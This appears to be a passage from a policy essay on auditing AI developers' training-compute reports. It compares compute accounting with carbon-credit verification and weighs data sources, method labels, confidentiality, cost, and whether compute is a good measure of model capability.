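Even honest reports may not account for all the operations that chips perform. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a company that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, because of recomputation. Under the EU guidelines, a correct report would omit a third of these operations, so an auditor would need a separate entry for them.

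Checking a total also cannot reveal work that a company has put in the wrong category. A company could move chip-hours from "training" to "customer service" without changing the total, just as Verra can shift expected clearing between forests within a jurisdiction's total.

Regulators could get the total from several places:

| Source of the total | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
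| Chip sales | Who owns enough chips for a large run | Rented chips, and what any chip was used for |
| Cloud companies' bills | How many chip-hours a developer rented | Developers' own data centres |
| Electricity use | When chips ran at high power for long periods | Whether they were training a model |
| Financial accounts | How much a company spent on compute | How much of it went into one model |

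*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites earlier recommendations that chip sellers report transfers and cloud companies report how much compute developers use. Erben and colleagues also favour cloud data, which doesn't come from the developer. But they note that a developer can split its work among several providers or belong to the same company as its provider, and that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that developers could voluntarily request the data as proof of compliance.

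Electricity use is a less precise guide. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power monitoring can already be used to detect large workloads, but on its own it cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

A broader total puts a weaker limit on how much compute one company could leave undeclared. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a global count of chips could not rule out a large amount of undeclared work. Even one company's spending is too broad a measure to expose a single undeclared run. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs for the third quarter of 2026 at almost $10 billion. If all of that had gone to chip-hours at $2 each,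 it would have bought about 5 billion chip-hours. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on the example chips needs about 7 million chip-hours, or 0.14% of that amount.

Company accounts may still help auditors find compute they have not been told about. Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, which gave outsiders their first largely audited view of its finances. But Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) noted in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the company had not yet filed its contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An auditor could use such contracts to work out where to look for logs.

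### A label for reporting methods

An independent body could approve methods for calculating compute, as the ICVCM approves carbon methodologies, and let companies say they used one. This is probably the least useful of the carbon reforms. Approval of a method does not show that a company applied it honestly, and the ICVCM approved VM0048 without publishing an estimate of the error in the methodology's risk maps.

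The carbon label also depends on buyers, some of whom pay more for labelled credits, but nobody buys compute reports. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI more generally, accepts that a label changes behaviour only when market and policy conditions "give it force". A regulator could help by adding a smaller margin for uncertainty to reports that use an approved method. But the EU could just require the method, so a label would be more useful under laws such as California's, which sets a threshold without prescribing how to calculate compute.

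### Limits of the comparison

Carbon developers earn more for every surplus tonne they are credited with, but an AI company whose models are far above 10²⁵ FLOP has little reason to misreport. That would change if regulators limited how much compute each company could use to improve capabilities, because every mislabelled chip-hour would let a company do more of that work than the limit allowed.

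Regulators have far fewer large AI developers to watch than carbon programmes have projects, and the EU can fine companies for breaking its rules. Voluntary carbon markets have relied more on the threat of suspension, and Kariba's developer withdrew from Verra's registry before compensating for its excess credits. Regulators may therefore not need to audit every compute report in depth. Such audits would be most useful for models just below a threshold.

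### Confidentiality and cost

Publishing a compute total could give away trade secrets. A competitor that has worked out how many active parameters a model has could divide the published total by six times that number to estimate how much data the company trained it on. For a total of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 100 billion active parameters, the estimate is 15 trillion tokens.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how redactions can limit an outside review. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic and was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

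A compute audit could keep more of its evidence private and still be useful, because the public mainly needs a total and an auditor's opinion. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware data for regulation partly because they consider it less sensitive than a model's design or training data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes technology that would let a company prove that none of its workloads belonged to a run above a threshold, without revealing the workloads. Such tools may take time. A self-described non-expert who reviewed the field on the forum LessWrong in December 2026 (*Recent work on AI workload verification*) judged that the tools for verifying an international agreement were not yet ready to deploy.

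Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor measures including the way the company divides its compute. This could test whether such access is practical, though a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it.

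Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed accounting would create administrative work and security risks. The extra work may be modest for the largest developers, which already track compute because it is expensive. Erben and colleagues would accept averages instead of a log from every chip, since hardware in a cluster of 100,000 chips fails about every 30 minutes. Recording every job in the company, as Dean and Larsen propose, would cost more and may be unnecessary if a regulator needs only one model's total.

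Without company records, outsiders have little information about compute use. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, writes that Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30, and that half of the models have no estimate. Developers have not published figures for any of the leading models. Ritchie argues that companies could publish their totals immediately, because they already need them for regulators. This would be useful and take little effort, but the totals would still be self-reported.

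### Is compute worth measuring this carefully?

Even a perfect compute report may be a poor guide to what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based more directly on capabilities. Its members might also prefer the freedom to decide how to test for those capabilities, but independent critics have similar doubts about relying on compute. Erben and colleagues discuss a 2024 critique in which Hooker argues that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that the link between compute and capability is becoming less predictable. They reply that compute should be used only to pick out models for closer examination, and that the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

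Recent evidence strengthens the objection. Some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's 2026 models used far less. This also weakens Erben and colleagues' proposal to investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, because an efficient developer would look the same as one that underreports its compute.

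The alternatives also have problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan points out that this measure does not reflect later reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. The results of capability tests depend on how much computation the tester allows. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that a model can reach a fixed computation limit on the longest tasks and appear less capable than it is.

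A company could influence the loss by choosing which text to calculate it on, or the test result by choosing how large a budget to give the test. Regulators who replaced compute with a better measure of capability would therefore still have to decide who sets the method and who sees the data.
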